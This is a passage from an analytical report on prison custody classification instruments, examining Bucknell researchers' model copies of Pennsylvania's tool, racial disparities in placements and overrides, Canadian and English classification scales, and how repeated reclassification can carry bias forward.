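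The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure are each right about some of the items. Alexander and Austin found that counsellors generally relied on the prisoner's own account for marital status and employment, and sometimes had no other source for criminal history. A prisoner who knew how the items were scored could slant those answers, but could not alter a disciplinary record. The same evaluation recommended showing prisoners more of their scores, because people who know that good conduct lowers their level have a reason to behave well. Dhar and colleagues treat the department's fear of manipulation as an admission that the tool is not objective, but people can cheat on an objective test, for example by memorising an eye chart.

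### Building the copies

In July 2018 the team asked the department for records relevant to parole decisions. Nine months later they received data on more than 280,000 people, of whom 146,793 had been in prison in one of the years they had asked about: 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012 and 2017. They used these records to train two random forests, which are large sets of decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the trees vote on the answer. One forest predicted custody level at initial classification and the other predicted it at reclassification. The forests matched the recorded level in 79 and 78 per cent of cases respectively.

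The researchers left overrides out of both models because very few people had complete records of both classifications and both override decisions, and because they wanted to examine the algorithm apart from the subjective judgement staff add.

The table shows each input's percentage contribution to the forests' predictions, with related inputs added together. The measure reflects how well questions about an input separate people at different custody levels. It tends to overstate the contribution of inputs with many possible values relative to yes-or-no inputs such as race.

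| Input | Initial classification | Reclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional adjustment score | 24 | not used |
| Disciplinary reports since last review | not used | 43 |
| Offence gravity | 20 | 9 |
| Earlier commitments | 15 | 10 |
| Marital status | 9 | not used |
| Prior record score | 8 | 6 |
| Age | 7 | 19 |
| Escape history | 7 | 5 |
| Race | 5 | 3 |
| Employment | 4 | not used |
| Initial custody level | not used | 4 |
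| Sex | 1 | 1 |

A points form is a sum with cut-offs, so a model with the right items could copy it almost perfectly. Errors in about one case in five suggest that the researchers lacked some of the inputs, and Harrison's lists support this. The copy of the initial classification form leaves out time to expected release. The reclassification copy lacks five of the ten official items: past violence in prison, the most severe recent report, and the three ratings for programmes, work and housing. In their place it uses earlier commitments, initial custody level, sex and race, none of which is on the official list. The lists date from 2000, and the department may have changed the forms since.

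The data also lacked people's actual scores for offence gravity and prior record. The researchers had only the statute for each offence, and one statute often covers a range of scores. Theft of services, for example, has a gravity score from 1 to 3, depending on the amount stolen. The researchers gave everyone the maximum, so a person who had stolen very little got the same gravity score as one who had stolen a lot. They also took the prior record score from the statute, without counting the person's earlier convictions, which may be why that score contributes little to the model.

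In a companion paper, *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* (2021), the team used only the 2017 records and fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how each input changes the odds of an outcome. The team added synthetic cases to balance the data when an outcome was rare, such as maximum custody, which had only 51 people out of 13,815 at initial classification. The best model of initial classification separated high custody (close or maximum) from low (minimum or medium). It averaged 0.83 on both precision, the share of its assignments to a class that were correct, and recall, the share of each class that it found. Each extra point of institutional adjustment roughly doubled the odds of high custody. At reclassification, each extra disciplinary report multiplied the odds by about 3.5.

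The two kinds of copy rank the tool's inputs differently. In the random forest for initial classification, offence gravity is the second most important input and race accounts for about 5 per cent. In the logistic model, the most important inputs were sex and three racial categories, and gravity, prior record and earlier commitments seemed to have little effect. The official form has an item for offence severity and none for race or sex. The most likely reason for the difference is that a logistic coefficient gives the effect of one unit, which is the whole difference between Black and non-Black but only one fourteenth of the range of the gravity score. A list of a copy's "most important" inputs is therefore weak evidence of what raises or lowers a score on the real form.

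### Gaps in custody levels and overrides

Dhar and colleagues measured the racial gaps directly from the department's records, so the gaps do not depend on the copies. Each cell below gives the percentage for the group, then for everyone else.

| Group | Initially in close or maximum custody | Institutional adjustment score above 2 | Override to a higher level | Override to a higher level, given a high adjustment score |
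|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 56 v 28 | 54 v 40 | 54 v 37 | 75 v 58 |
| Hispanic | 51 v 39 | 52 v 47 | 42 v 44 | 69 v 66 |
| Over 45 | 23 v 42 | 25 v 52 | 51 v 43 | 83 v 65 |
| Female | 15 v 41 | 45 v 48 | 27 v 45 | 50 v 67 |

Black people were twice as likely as others to start in close or maximum custody. The comparison group includes Hispanic people, who also started there more often than average, so the gap between Black and white people is probably wider.

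Dhar and colleagues present their override figures, 54 per cent for Black people and 37 per cent for others, as the chance that a member of each group receives an override to a higher level. These figures cannot be shares of everyone in each group, because the companion paper found only 253 upward overrides at initial classification in the 2017 data, and Harrison put the overall override rate at 7 per cent. The figures make sense if they cover only people who received an override. In that case, they show that Black people's overrides were more often upward, but not whether Black people received more overrides.

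Among people with a high institutional adjustment score, the racial gap in upward overrides is again 17 points. The adjustment score does not explain the gap, but other facts might. Department policy makes some overrides mandatory and labels certain offences, such as homicide and most sex offences, as problematic. When the companion paper included such offences in its override model, race was not a significant predictor at initial classification, but with 253 upward overrides the model could easily have missed a real effect. Race was significant at reclassification, where there were 2,797 upward overrides. Both models poorly predicted who would be moved up, and the data did not separate mandatory overrides from discretionary ones.

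The size of these gaps may also depend on which records are complete. Among the 13,815 people with full initial records in 2017, 56 per cent were in close or maximum custody, the same rate as for Black people alone in the table. Harrison said the department had designed the forms to put about 17 per cent of people in close custody. New arrivals will tend to score higher than the prison population as a whole, but department policy may also raise the rate, because it puts newly received people at level 4 until staff classify them. If the data include those placements, the copies are partly fitted to an administrative default unrelated to the points.

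### Changing the inputs

Dhar and colleagues also tested how easily a small change in a person's record would change the custody level. They ran six such experiments on the initial copy and also ran a simulation that applied the reclassification copy year after year.

In the first experiment, the researchers took everyone at one custody level and created synthetic people by drawing each input separately from that group, for example one person's age and another's offence. Many of these synthetic people landed at a different level, which the researchers took as a sign of instability. But any points form would give a similar result. On the invented form in the first section, a 30-year-old with a high-severity offence and no violence during an earlier term scores 6, which is medium. So does a 30-year-old with a low-severity offence and a record of violence in prison. If their offences were swapped,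 one would score 10, which is maximum, and the other 2, which is minimum. Their levels would change because the swap makes one record worse and the other better.

The second experiment changed only one randomly chosen input for a real person, which is a fairer test. Most people below maximum kept their custody level, though a significant number did not. Results for people at maximum varied widely, but staff assign that level outside the form, so a copy of the form has little basis for predicting it.

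The team then repeated both experiments separately for Black and white people. When it redrew every input, the synthetic Black people ended up only at minimum and medium. Dhar and colleagues inferred that Black people's real levels were too high, since slightly different facts would have lowered them. But redrawing every input changes the facts more than slightly, and the more controlled experiment, which changed one input, points the other way. In that experiment, Black people below maximum were more likely than white people to stay at their level or move up.

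In a fifth experiment the researchers varied only the numerical inputs, within a margin of error. At every level except medium, most synthetic people changed level. In the last experiment they raised and lowered the four most important inputs by 10 per cent. Raising offence gravity increased the average level of people at minimum by 22 per cent, roughly what would happen if four in ten of them moved up one level. Changing the prior record score had almost no effect, perhaps because its scale is smaller. Ten per cent of a prior record score between 1 and 4 is at most 0.4, and decision trees mostly split between whole numbers, so such a change rarely moves anyone across a split. Ten per cent of a gravity score above 5 is more than half a point, which is often enough to move someone across. The researchers had to fill in gravity with the statutory maximum, and if a 10 per cent change in it can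 move so many people, that approximation could have moved many too.

In a separate test, the team looked for counterfactuals, meaning versions of a person with the same record but a different race, age group or sex. They built a simpler model, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a person to high or low custody according to the most similar people in the data. They measured similarity by adding up the differences on each input. Then they changed a person's race, age group or sex by a few steps and checked whether the classification changed. It did for 107 of 500 people, or 21.4 per cent.

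That figure combines race, age and sex, and it counts flips in both directions. One published example is a middle-aged Hispanic man in high custody who would be in low custody if he were Black. The form scores age, so changing a person's age should sometimes change their custody level, but it has no race item, so changing only their race would not change the real score. In the nearest-neighbour model, changing race compares the person with a different set of neighbours. A flip therefore shows that people of another race with similar values on four inputs tended to be at another level. This is evidence of a disparity among people with similar records, though the four inputs cover less than half of the form.

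These experiments do establish that some people's custody level depends on a single fact. This matters most where staff disagree about the fact, as they do with the institutional adjustment score. Dhar and colleagues describe it as a measure of how well a new arrival is expected to adjust to prison, with no published explanation of how staff calculate it. Alexander and Austin describe it as a rating of past conduct in custody, including time in jail before arrival. They found that jail information was often missing and that counsellors disagreed about whether it counted. When four counsellors scored the same four files, agreement on this item was 63 per cent, the lowest of any item on the custody form. The difference between "satisfactory" and "marginal" was four points, and the whole medium custody range spanned only nine. All four counsellors still reached the same level for every file,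 but someone near a cut-off could have moved up or down depending on who filled in the form.

### Why a faithful copy cannot show over-classification

Dhar and colleagues found that, for each group, the copy's predicted rate of high custody matched the historical rate to two decimal places. They concluded that the copy was as fair as the tool itself. The match shows that the copy was faithful, which is useful to check before relying on it, but it doesn't show whether the placements were warranted.

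Part of the agreement is close to automatic. Fitting a logistic regression that includes an indicator for a group makes the average predicted rate for that group equal the actual rate in the data. A random forest doesn't guarantee this, but one with race, age and sex among its inputs will usually come close. It can misclassify many individuals and still match the group rates, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

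Suppose a prison admits 100 Black and 100 non-Black people and puts 56 and 28 of them, respectively, in high custody, as in the Pennsylvania figures. In one version of this prison, those 84 people are exactly the ones who would commit serious misconduct if everyone lived under the same conditions. In another version, only 28 people in each group would do so, and the form puts an extra 28 Black people in high custody for no good reason. If the records are the same in both versions, the copy will be the same too, as will its accuracy, group rates and counterfactuals. Only data on later conduct could distinguish the two versions, and the researchers did not use later conduct as an outcome. Their data included disciplinary reports since the last review, but they used these only to predict the next custody level.

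The Pennsylvania copies include race, and the weight on race can reflect items the researchers did not have, just as the weight on low family contact in the Canadian example reflected a group difference that the form did not record. Suppose the form gives 4 points to anyone with more than five years to serve, and this applies to 60 per cent of Black people and 35 per cent of others with the same recorded offence. Race will then appear to add 4 × 0.25 = 1 point, although the form never uses it. This would not show that the tool is fair, since longer sentences may themselves come from unequal charging or sentencing. The weight on race in a copy therefore cannot show where the inequality entered.

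The adjustment score creates a similar difficulty. Black people had high scores more often, 54 per cent against 40. Comparing people with equal scores is sound if the ratings were accurate, but it hides part of the bias if jail staff and counsellors rated Black people's conduct more harshly. Testing a copy cannot show which is true, because the copy uses the ratings as recorded.

The department has data on conduct after placement, which the Bucknell studies lack. Harrison reported that it analysed misconduct by custody level every month, and that people in close custody had more misconduct and more assaults than those at lower levels. In 1997 this monitoring showed that the form was over-classifying women, because their misconduct rates differed from what the designers had expected, and the department adjusted it. Harrison's testimony doesn't break these results down by race, as the Bucknell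 studies do for placements. Comparing placements with later misconduct by race would be a more direct test than using a copy of the form, although it would not show whether staff record misconduct evenly.

### The researchers' case against the tool

The Bucknell team also objects to the tool's purpose and data. Its historical paper, *Analyzing a Carceral Algorithm used by the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections* (2021), argues that the tool puts incapacitation and control ahead of rehabilitation, although it informs rehabilitation plans and parole. The paper also argues that some of what happens to a person at a given custody level, such as further discipline, becomes an input to the state's parole algorithm. It reports racial bias, errors and omissions in the data. Missing data limit the team's copies of the tool too, since the companion paper acknowledges that any bias in who has complete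 records would carry over to its models.

The department's own account lends support to the historical argument. One of its stated objectives was for the tool to drive "heads, beds and budgets", and Harrison described monthly checks of whether the forms were producing the planned share of people at each level. But the objectives also included reducing over-classification, and Harrison presented the tool as a way to reward good behaviour as well.

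Dhar and colleagues also object that the tool relies on facts people cannot change while in prison, such as earlier commitments and the original offence. That fairly describes initial classification. At reclassification, however, recent disciplinary reports matter most in their own copy, and Alexander and Austin found that most people could work their way down to minimum custody through good conduct, whatever their criminal record. How far this answers the objection depends on how staff use disciplinary reports. In the early 1990s, a report for assault added 10 or 11 points and almost always led to the highest custody level. Staff thought this too severe and avoided it by rescoring only some of the people they had written up.

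*Algorithmic Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Dhar, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, concluded that the tool fails the team's definitions of fairness for age, gender and race and has "a level of arbitrariness". The tool fails on age partly by design, since the form scores age openly and younger people tend to break more rules. The charge of arbitrariness is strongest for the adjustment score, because trained counsellors scored the same files differently. For race, the studies show that Black people were much more likely to start in high custody under a scoring system that neither they nor outside researchers could check. It remains unclear whether those custody levels were higher than their risk warranted.

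## Past decisions as scored items, and the effect of repeated reclassification

A risk instrument can carry old judgements forward even if its designers fit it to later conduct instead of staff decisions. Most of the facts on a custody form began as somebody's decision. For example, a prosecutor chose a charge, an officer wrote a report, and a counsellor rated how a new arrival had behaved in jail. These decisions count towards the score whatever the instrument is meant to predict, and the total does not show who made them.

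### Who decided the facts on the form

The current offence and the criminal record come from police, prosecutors and courts. Dhar and colleagues note that Pennsylvania's gravity score is based on the initial charge, which for some people is decades old. Prosecutors often have a choice of charges for the same act, and many convictions follow a plea bargain. *Compounding Injustice* (O'Brien, 2021) describes Terrence Wilkerson, whom police arrested in 2000, at 19, for a robbery he did not commit. He could not pay bail, spent ten months in jail and accepted a plea agreement that sent him to state prison for two years. Seventeen years later police arrested him for another robbery he had not committed, and a bail risk assessment counted the old conviction. A custody form with an item for earlier convictions would have counted it too.

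Prison staff supply most of the other facts. Correctional Service of Canada's *Interim Policy bulletin 650* (2019) lists every item on the men's reclassification scale that took effect that November. The table groups the items by what they record, and the last column gives the difference between the lowest and highest scores a man can get on each group.

| What the items record | Items | Points at stake |
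|---|---|---|
| Staff ratings | progress on the correctional plan, motivation, drugs and alcohol, psychological concerns | 9.0 |
| Rule-breaking since the last review | serious offences, minor offences, recorded incidents | 4.5 |
| Privileges | pay grade, escorted absences, unescorted absences and work releases | 3.5 |
| History carried over from the admission scale | earlier incidents, escapes | 3.0 |
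| Detention referral or life sentence | one item | 1.5 |
| Transfer to a structured intervention unit | one item | 1.0 |
| Age | one item | 0.5 |

Of the 23 points at stake, only the half point for age does not depend on an official's decision. Staff ratings carry twice as many points as recorded rule-breaking. For example, a 40-year-old man might have no misconduct, no earlier incidents, a good pay grade, no drug or psychological problems on file and no temporary absences. If his parole officer rates him fully motivated and finds that he has dealt with the problems in his plan, he scores 12.5, well inside minimum. If the officer rates him "partially" on both, he scores 16.0, which is medium, although staff may choose either level at exactly that score. Three successful escorted absences would take off 2 points and return him to minimum, but the prison decides who gets them.

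Under Correctional Service of Canada's *Commissioner's Directive 710-6* (2019), a parole officer or primary worker completes every review, so the person who rates a man's motivation probably also influences the recommended security level. An officer who sees him every week may well know things that are not in his file, but such ratings can also vary with ethnicity. Prison Reform Trust's *Lammy Five Years On* (2023) cites a Youth Justice Board study in England and Wales which found that ethnicity influenced probation officers' assessments of how likely young people were to reoffend.

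Items that look like plain counts can also be broad. The women's scale counts every incident on file, regardless of its severity, the woman's role in it or whether she was convicted. A woman with three incidents scores 5 points higher than one with none, on a scale where the whole medium band is about 9 points wide. For the item on being unlawfully at large, staff may answer yes without an official record if they are certain that it happened.

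Security staff contribute the facts that are hardest to check. On the men's scale, incidents are counted partly from "preventive security information", which security staff collect. Farrell MacDonald and colleagues suggested that the prison service explore adding "security threat group association", the official term for gang membership, to that scale. Security staff often assign this label without the hearing that a disciplinary charge requires, and a man can keep it for years without ever breaking a rule.

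### Removing segregation from the Canadian scale

Until 2019 the men's scale gave 3.0 points to a man whom staff had segregated since his last review and 0.5 to anyone else. He got the same score whether staff had segregated him because he threatened others or because others threatened him. If staff segregate one group more readily, the item gives that group more points on average. Black men in England were more likely than other men to report that staff had segregated them, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Racial divisions in prisons*.

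Canada's prison service dropped the item because Parliament was abolishing segregation, which would soon leave it nothing to count, and not because of evidence of bias. The removal is still a useful test of how much one item based on past decisions contributes, because Farrell MacDonald and colleagues rescored past reviews without it. They split 6,281 reviews at random into two halves, used the first to choose new cut-offs and checked the results on the second.

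In the first half, staff had segregated, since their last review, 2 per cent of the men rated minimum, 50 per cent of those rated medium and 98 per cent of those rated maximum (all but 8 of 436 ratings). Part of this difference comes from the scoring. On the old form, maximum began at 27 points, so a segregated man needed 24 from the other fourteen items and anyone else needed 26.5. A segregated man stayed at minimum with up to 13.5 points from those items, and anyone else with up to 16. The new form sets these limits at 24.5 and 15.5 for everyone.

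Under these cut-offs, the new form moved up only men who had not been in segregation and moved down only men who had. In the first half, 179 reviews went up and 174 went down. Of those that went up, 132 went from minimum to medium, and those men had done nothing to cause the change.

The 132 men moved out of minimum because Farrell MacDonald and colleagues wanted about as many reviews to move up a level as down. They also tried a version that kept men at minimum up to 16.0 points, which would have left all 132 there. It matched the old levels in 92.5 per cent of reviews, against 88.8 per cent for the version they adopted, but they rejected it because it moved 6.1 per cent of reviews down and only 1.5 per cent up. They wanted to keep the numbers at each level fairly steady as well as to agree with the old form, and as a result men with no segregation on their record lost some of the benefit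 of having avoided it.

Removing a staff decision from the form did not help Indigenous men on balance either. Over both halves, 5.9 per cent of their reviews went up and 4.6 per cent went down, compared with 5.5 and 5.4 per cent for other men. The difference is small enough to be chance. Still, removing a suspect item will not necessarily help the group that critics worry about, because the new cut-offs can offset any reduction in that group's scores.

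The evidence on validity is weaker than the prison service suggests in concluding that the adjusted scale is "reliable and valid". In the first half, 26 per cent of men rated minimum on the new form later had a disciplinary charge, compared with 40 per cent at medium and 63 per cent at maximum. The AUC was .60 in the first half and .61 in the second. The levels staff actually chose predicted charges slightly better, with AUCs of .62 and .63. All four figures are well below the .70 the agency calls good. Farrell MacDonald and colleagues do not give the old form's AUC for the same men, so their study cannot show whether the segregation item had improved prediction. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items on a scale go together, fell from .68 to .64, as it often does when a scale loses an item.

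The new form agreed with the final placement in 77 per cent of cases. In its 2018 study of the old form, Correctional Service of Canada counted about 15 per cent of reviews as inconsistent, though the two studies may treat scores near a cut-off differently. Staff also knew about each man's segregation when they chose his security level, so a form that leaves it out would probably match their decisions less often.

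Correctional Service of Canada put into use a scale that the researchers had not tested. The 2019 bulletin replaced the segregation item with one for time in a structured intervention unit, the replacement for segregation. The decision to isolate someone therefore still raises the score, but by less. The difference is 1 point for men and 2 for women, compared with 2.5 and 6.45 under the old item. Correctional Service of Canada cited two studies from September 2019 in support of the revised scales, but both had examined the removal of the segregation item, and the new units had not yet opened. It also kept the men's cut-offs that Farrell MacDonald and colleagues had chosen for fourteen items, although the form now had fifteen. Staff could still consider past periods of segregation in their written assessment for up to two years.

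### Confidential intelligence in England and Wales

Prisons in England and Wales place men in one of four categories, from A, the most secure, to D, for open prisons. According to the Police Foundation, a policing think tank, staff had based the choice on offence type and sentence length. In 2018 the government announced a digital tool that would add data from police and other law enforcement agencies, to help find prisoners who appeared low-risk but were running organised crime from their cells. It said that pilots of the tool had led it to move 12 prolific criminals.

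The consultancy Deloitte developed the first version. The Ministry of Justice tested it on 269 prisoners and finished its evaluation in August 2018. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Prisoner risk algorithm could program in racism*, published in 2019, drew on a copy of the evaluation obtained through a freedom of information request. By the Bureau's count, the new system raised the category of 5 of 32 prisoners from ethnic minorities (16 per cent) and 16 of 230 white prisoners (7 per cent).

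The evaluation warned that existing bias might lead to more intelligence reports on minority prisoners and, because the tool relied on those reports, to more of these prisoners moving up. But it concluded that there was "no evidence of discrimination". The figures neither support that reassurance nor show bias. If the tool had treated both groups alike, chance would still have produced a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in ten. If two fewer minority prisoners had moved up, their rate would have been 9 per cent, close to the white rate. After a challenge from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the ministry accepted that the sample was too small to judge the effect by ethnicity.

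Staff rejected the tool's suggested category in 20 cases, so they did not simply accept it. The ministry also found that the tool had led to some people being placed in closed prisons when they could have gone to open ones, and promised to change this. Police intelligence is harder to correct this way. The Police Foundation notes that police databases inevitably contain opinions, lies and errors, and that their contents depend on police priorities, which change with political pressure. Detectives can allow for this because they read each item in context and see a code for its reliability. Nobody outside government knew how reliable an item had to be before the tool would use it, because the ministry refused even to name the databases.

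The tool was running in nine prisons by March 2020 and is still in use as the Digital Categorisation Service. The *Security Categorisation Policy Framework* (2025), issued by HMPPS, the prison and probation service for England and Wales, sets the rules for its use. At initial classification, the tool suggests a category as a starting point, which staff must review and change where appropriate. At later reviews, it gathers risk information and records the decision. Between December 2023 and November 2024, staff used it for about 50,000 initial decisions and 83,000 reviews.

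Since April 2025 the security department has had to contribute to every review, which gives intelligence a firmer place in the process than it had in the pilot. Under the framework, good behaviour alone is not enough for a lower category, because someone who behaves well may be bullying others or organising crime out of sight. That concern is reasonable, but the rule weakens the usual route to a lower level, which is a clean year. A prisoner with a clean record can lose a lower category over an intelligence report that he cannot read. Staff may withhold the source, but if the information is critical to the decision they must describe it in enough detail for him to respond. Prisons must also analyse decisions by ethnicity and other protected characteristics, but when the Prison Reform Trust reviewed the public data in 2023, it found no published figures by ethnicity on either categorisation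 or segregation. The gap between ethnic groups in the pilot is therefore still the best-known evidence on a tool that has since informed well over 100,000 decisions a year.

Two statistical scores bring in further records. One comes from OASys, the service's general assessment of risk and need, which must be up to date before staff can complete a review. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* quotes the ministry's head of risk assessment data science as saying that its algorithms use the Police National Computer for data on both risk factors and reoffending. The other score predicts how many violent incidents a person will be involved in over the next year. HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, the official description of the model, lists age and several measures of past assaults in custody as inputs. HMPPS trained the model on about 45,000 people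 to predict recorded assaults.

HMPPS checked the estimator for bias by confirming that age is the only protected characteristic used as a direct input, that people of similar age and history get similar estimates, and that no input is an unjustified stand-in for group membership. These checks rule out some obvious faults, and staff probably have less discretion over assaults than over insolence or disobedience. But none of the checks tests whether the assault record is correct, so the estimator can pass all three and still score two men differently because one prison records scuffles that another ignores.

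### How one review feeds the next

The custody level set at one review affects what staff score at the next. Officers watch people at higher levels more closely, so they see and record more rule-breaking, and a higher level may also change how people behave. Those at high levels usually have fewer chances of a good job or a temporary absence, and the Canadian scale gives more points to men who have neither. Someone placed too high one year can therefore arrive at the next review with a worse record than he would have had at the right level, which then justifies keeping him there.

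A simple equation shows when this matters most. Take two groups whose members would behave the same under the same conditions, and let g(t) be the gap between their average custody levels after review t. Then

g(t+1) = k·g(t) + d

where k is the share of the gap that carries over to the next review, and d is the new bias that each cycle adds, for instance because officers write up one group more readily. Suppose the groups start level, k is 0.5 and d is 0.2 of a custody level. After the first review the gap is 0.2. Half of that carries over and another 0.2 arrives, which makes 0.3, then 0.35, and so on towards 0.4. At that point each review removes 0.2 and adds 0.2. For any k below 1, the gap settles at d/(1 − k). The table shows how much depends on k when d stays at 0.2.

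| k | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Review 5 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.22 | no limit |

When k is above 1, the gap in the equation grows without limit. In a prison with four levels, the gap cannot exceed three levels, so in practice it would grow until most of one group was at the top level or most of the other was at the bottom.

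If bias occurs only once, the gap it creates fades whenever k is below 1. A gap of 0.4 at admission, with k at 0.5 and no new bias, falls to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 over the next three reviews. If bias recurs, the gap persists, even when each review adds only a little. With k at 0.5 and 0.2 added at every review, a study of first reviews would find a gap of 0.2, half of what the system will eventually produce. A study of later reviews that compares only people who held the same level the year before would also find 0.2, because it treats the inherited half of the gap as a legitimate difference.

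Designers can influence k through the items they choose. If an item counts only the past year's offences, older ones can affect the score only through what happened since. The Canadian men's scale also includes up to 2.5 points for incidents recorded at admission, and those points count at every review. Giving old facts less weight at reclassification, as many US forms do, lowers k.

O'Brien makes a stronger claim about the path from arrest to parole. Each decision, O'Brien argues, feeds the next assessment, and small early errors grow as they do in a chaotic system until the pattern is "for all practical purposes, irreversible". In the equation, an early error can grow this way only if k is above 1. If k is below 1, lasting harm comes from fresh bias at each stage, and removing that bias would let the gap close. O'Brien acknowledges that empirical research on these cascades is lacking, and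 the Canadian and Pennsylvania studies do not estimate k for prisons either.

### The Pennsylvania simulation

Dhar and colleagues tried to observe such a loop by running their reclassification model repeatedly. They sampled people at each custody level and predicted each person's next level. They then entered that prediction as the previous level, added a year to the person's age, kept everything else fixed and ran the model again.

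Average levels fell over time, except among people who started at level 2, the lowest level the form assigns. The researchers expected this decline because older people score lower. Individual levels changed less steadily. One person who started at level 5 soon dropped to 3 and then alternated between 3 and 4. People who started at level 5 also ended up lower on average than those who started at 4. Dhar and colleagues suspect that some of them were only briefly in solitary confinement when the department collected the data.

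They then compared 100 Black and 100 white people at each starting level over eight reviews. The table gives the number of levels moved each year per 100 people, counting moves up and down.

| Custody level at the start | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 24.7 |

Dhar and colleagues emphasise that Black people who start at level 2 change level ten times as fast as white people. The ratio is large because the white rate is very low. Over 800 simulated person-years in each group, the rates come to about 27 moves for Black people and two or three for white people. Among people who start at level 3, white people moved slightly more often. A person who goes quickly from level 4 to level 2 also counts as volatile, so frequent movement does not in itself mean harsher treatment. The result at level 2 is the most worrying, because level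 2 is the bottom of the form's range and a person's first move from there can only be up.

The simulation is a weak test of a feedback loop because it leaves out the main route by which one could operate. Disciplinary reports account for 43 per cent of the reclassification model's predictive importance, but each person's number of reports is fixed for the whole run, so closer supervision cannot add to it and a quiet year at a lower level cannot reduce it. Only the previous level feeds back. It accounts for 4 per cent of predictive importance, and its effect was fitted using people's initial level, not their level the year before. Since the model always produces the same output from the same inputs, any change in a person's level comes from ageing or from the previous level.

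The racial differences could therefore reflect the race variables in the model or differences in people's starting records, so they do not show that reclassification itself widens the gap. Dhar and colleagues call the work preliminary and say they lacked yearly data on individuals. A better simulation would draw each person's misconduct reports for the coming year from the rates at the custody level the model had just assigned. The department's monthly monitoring of misconduct could supply those rates.

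### How far the comparison with predictive policing holds

Dhar and colleagues took the idea from research on predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) described how such software, when it learns from biased records of drug crime, sends police back to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, which become still more over-policed. Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018) explained the effect mathematically with a Pólya urn, which in its basic form holds balls of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour.

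Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but past records show 6 crimes in one and 4 in the other. Software sends police patrols to each neighbourhood in proportion to its recorded crimes, and each patrol finds one crime. The first neighbourhood gets 60 per cent of patrols on average, so it supplies 60 per cent of new records. After 100 patrols, the expected count is 66 to 44. The records never show that the neighbourhoods have equal crime, because police record crimes only where the software sends them. If patrols find crime slightly more often in one neighbourhood, its share of the records climbs towards 100 per cent.

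Prisons differ from policed neighbourhoods in ways that should usually keep k lower. Police patrols are limited, and a neighbourhood without them produces few records, but prison staff supervise and review everyone, including people at minimum custody. Someone placed too high can still have a clean year, and that year counts in their score. Custody forms also limit how far a long record can raise the score. On the Canadian men's scale, ten serious offences in a review period add no more points than three. Many items count only what has happened since the last review, and people grow older, which lowers their scores on most forms.

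A points form keeps the same weights until somebody revises it, while patrol software is repeatedly retrained on records it helps to create. That difference narrows as prisons adopt fitted models. HMPPS plans to re-evaluate its violence estimator at least every 18 months, and if it retrains the model, the new data will include assaults in prisons where the earlier version helped to place people.

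The prison feedback loop could be stronger than the policing one in one respect. Sending a patrol to a street mainly changes what police see there, whereas a custody level may change a person's conduct as well as the record of it, because it determines whom he lives with, how he spends his day and what he stands to lose by breaking a rule.

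## How a custody placement changes the conduct that is later measured

Custody level can raise or lower the number of misconduct reports a person receives. Locked cells, extra officers and less time with other prisoners leave fewer chances to break rules, which researchers call suppression. Harsher conditions and more dangerous neighbours can provoke misconduct, and closer watching can add reports even if a person behaves as before. Prison records rarely separate provoked misconduct from extra detection, since both appear as more reports.

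Most of the causal evidence comes from California, which uses points to sort men into four levels. *The Effect of Facility Security Classification on Serious Rules Violation Reports* (Tahamont, 2019) gives the 2009 ranges as up to 18 points for Level I (minimum), 19 to 27 for Level II (medium), 28 to 51 for Level III (close) and 52 or more for Level IV (maximum). Level II prisons are mostly open dormitories, with about 15 officers per 100 prisoners. Level III prisons are mostly cells, with about 18. Level IV prisons have about 22 officers per 100 prisoners and average five lockdowns a month, compared with two at Levels II and III.

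### Why misconduct rates by level cannot settle the question

Tahamont's data cover about 60,000 men. The table shows the percentage at each level who had at least one rules violation report between two reviews.

| Type of report | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most serious, such as murder, rape or drug distribution | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Intermediate | 5.9 | 11.5 | 17.4 |
| Least serious, such as gambling, bartering or refusing work | 11.9 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
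| Any report | 16.9 | 24.3 | 30.9 |

Prisons place people at higher custody levels because they expect more trouble from them, so misconduct rates would rise with custody level even if the level itself had no effect. The rates would rise more steeply if higher levels provoked misconduct, and would still rise if higher levels suppressed it by less than the difference in risk. Tahamont cites a review by Steiner and colleagues (2014) of close to 100 studies, in which 78 per cent of the statistical models linked maximum security with more misconduct. Most of those models show only that the two are correlated.

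A randomised trial in California shows how much sorting people into custody levels matters. From November 1998, the state randomly assigned new arrivals to be scored on either its existing form or a revised one, and followed each person for 24 months. *Randomized Experiment Testing Inmate Classification Systems* (Berk, Ladd and colleagues, 2003) describes the trial, and *Conducting a Randomized Field Experiment for the California Department of Corrections* (Berk, 2004) gives the results for 9,656 people scored on the old form and 9,662 on the new one.

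| Level | Share placed there, old form | Share placed there, new form | With misconduct, old form | With misconduct, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 33.5 | 25.5 | 34 | 29 |
| II | 30.4 | 31.9 | 33 | 30 |
| III | 12.6 | 21.4 | 48 | 53 |
| IV | 5.2 | 4.5 | 52 | 50 |

Berk attributes the lower misconduct rate at Level I and the higher rate at Level III to the new form, which moved more difficult people from Level I to Level III. Someone who saw only the last two columns might think instead that Level I had become calmer and Level III more violent. Weighting each rate by the number of people at that level gives a total of about 37 per cent with misconduct under both forms.

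The equal totals are weak evidence that placement has no effect, because the trial randomised the scoring form and most people would have gone to the same level under either form. The new form sent an additional 9 per cent or so of all arrivals to Level III. Even if Level III had changed those people's chance of misconduct by ten percentage points, the overall misconduct rate would have changed by less than one percentage point, which is too little for a trial of this size to detect reliably.

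### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

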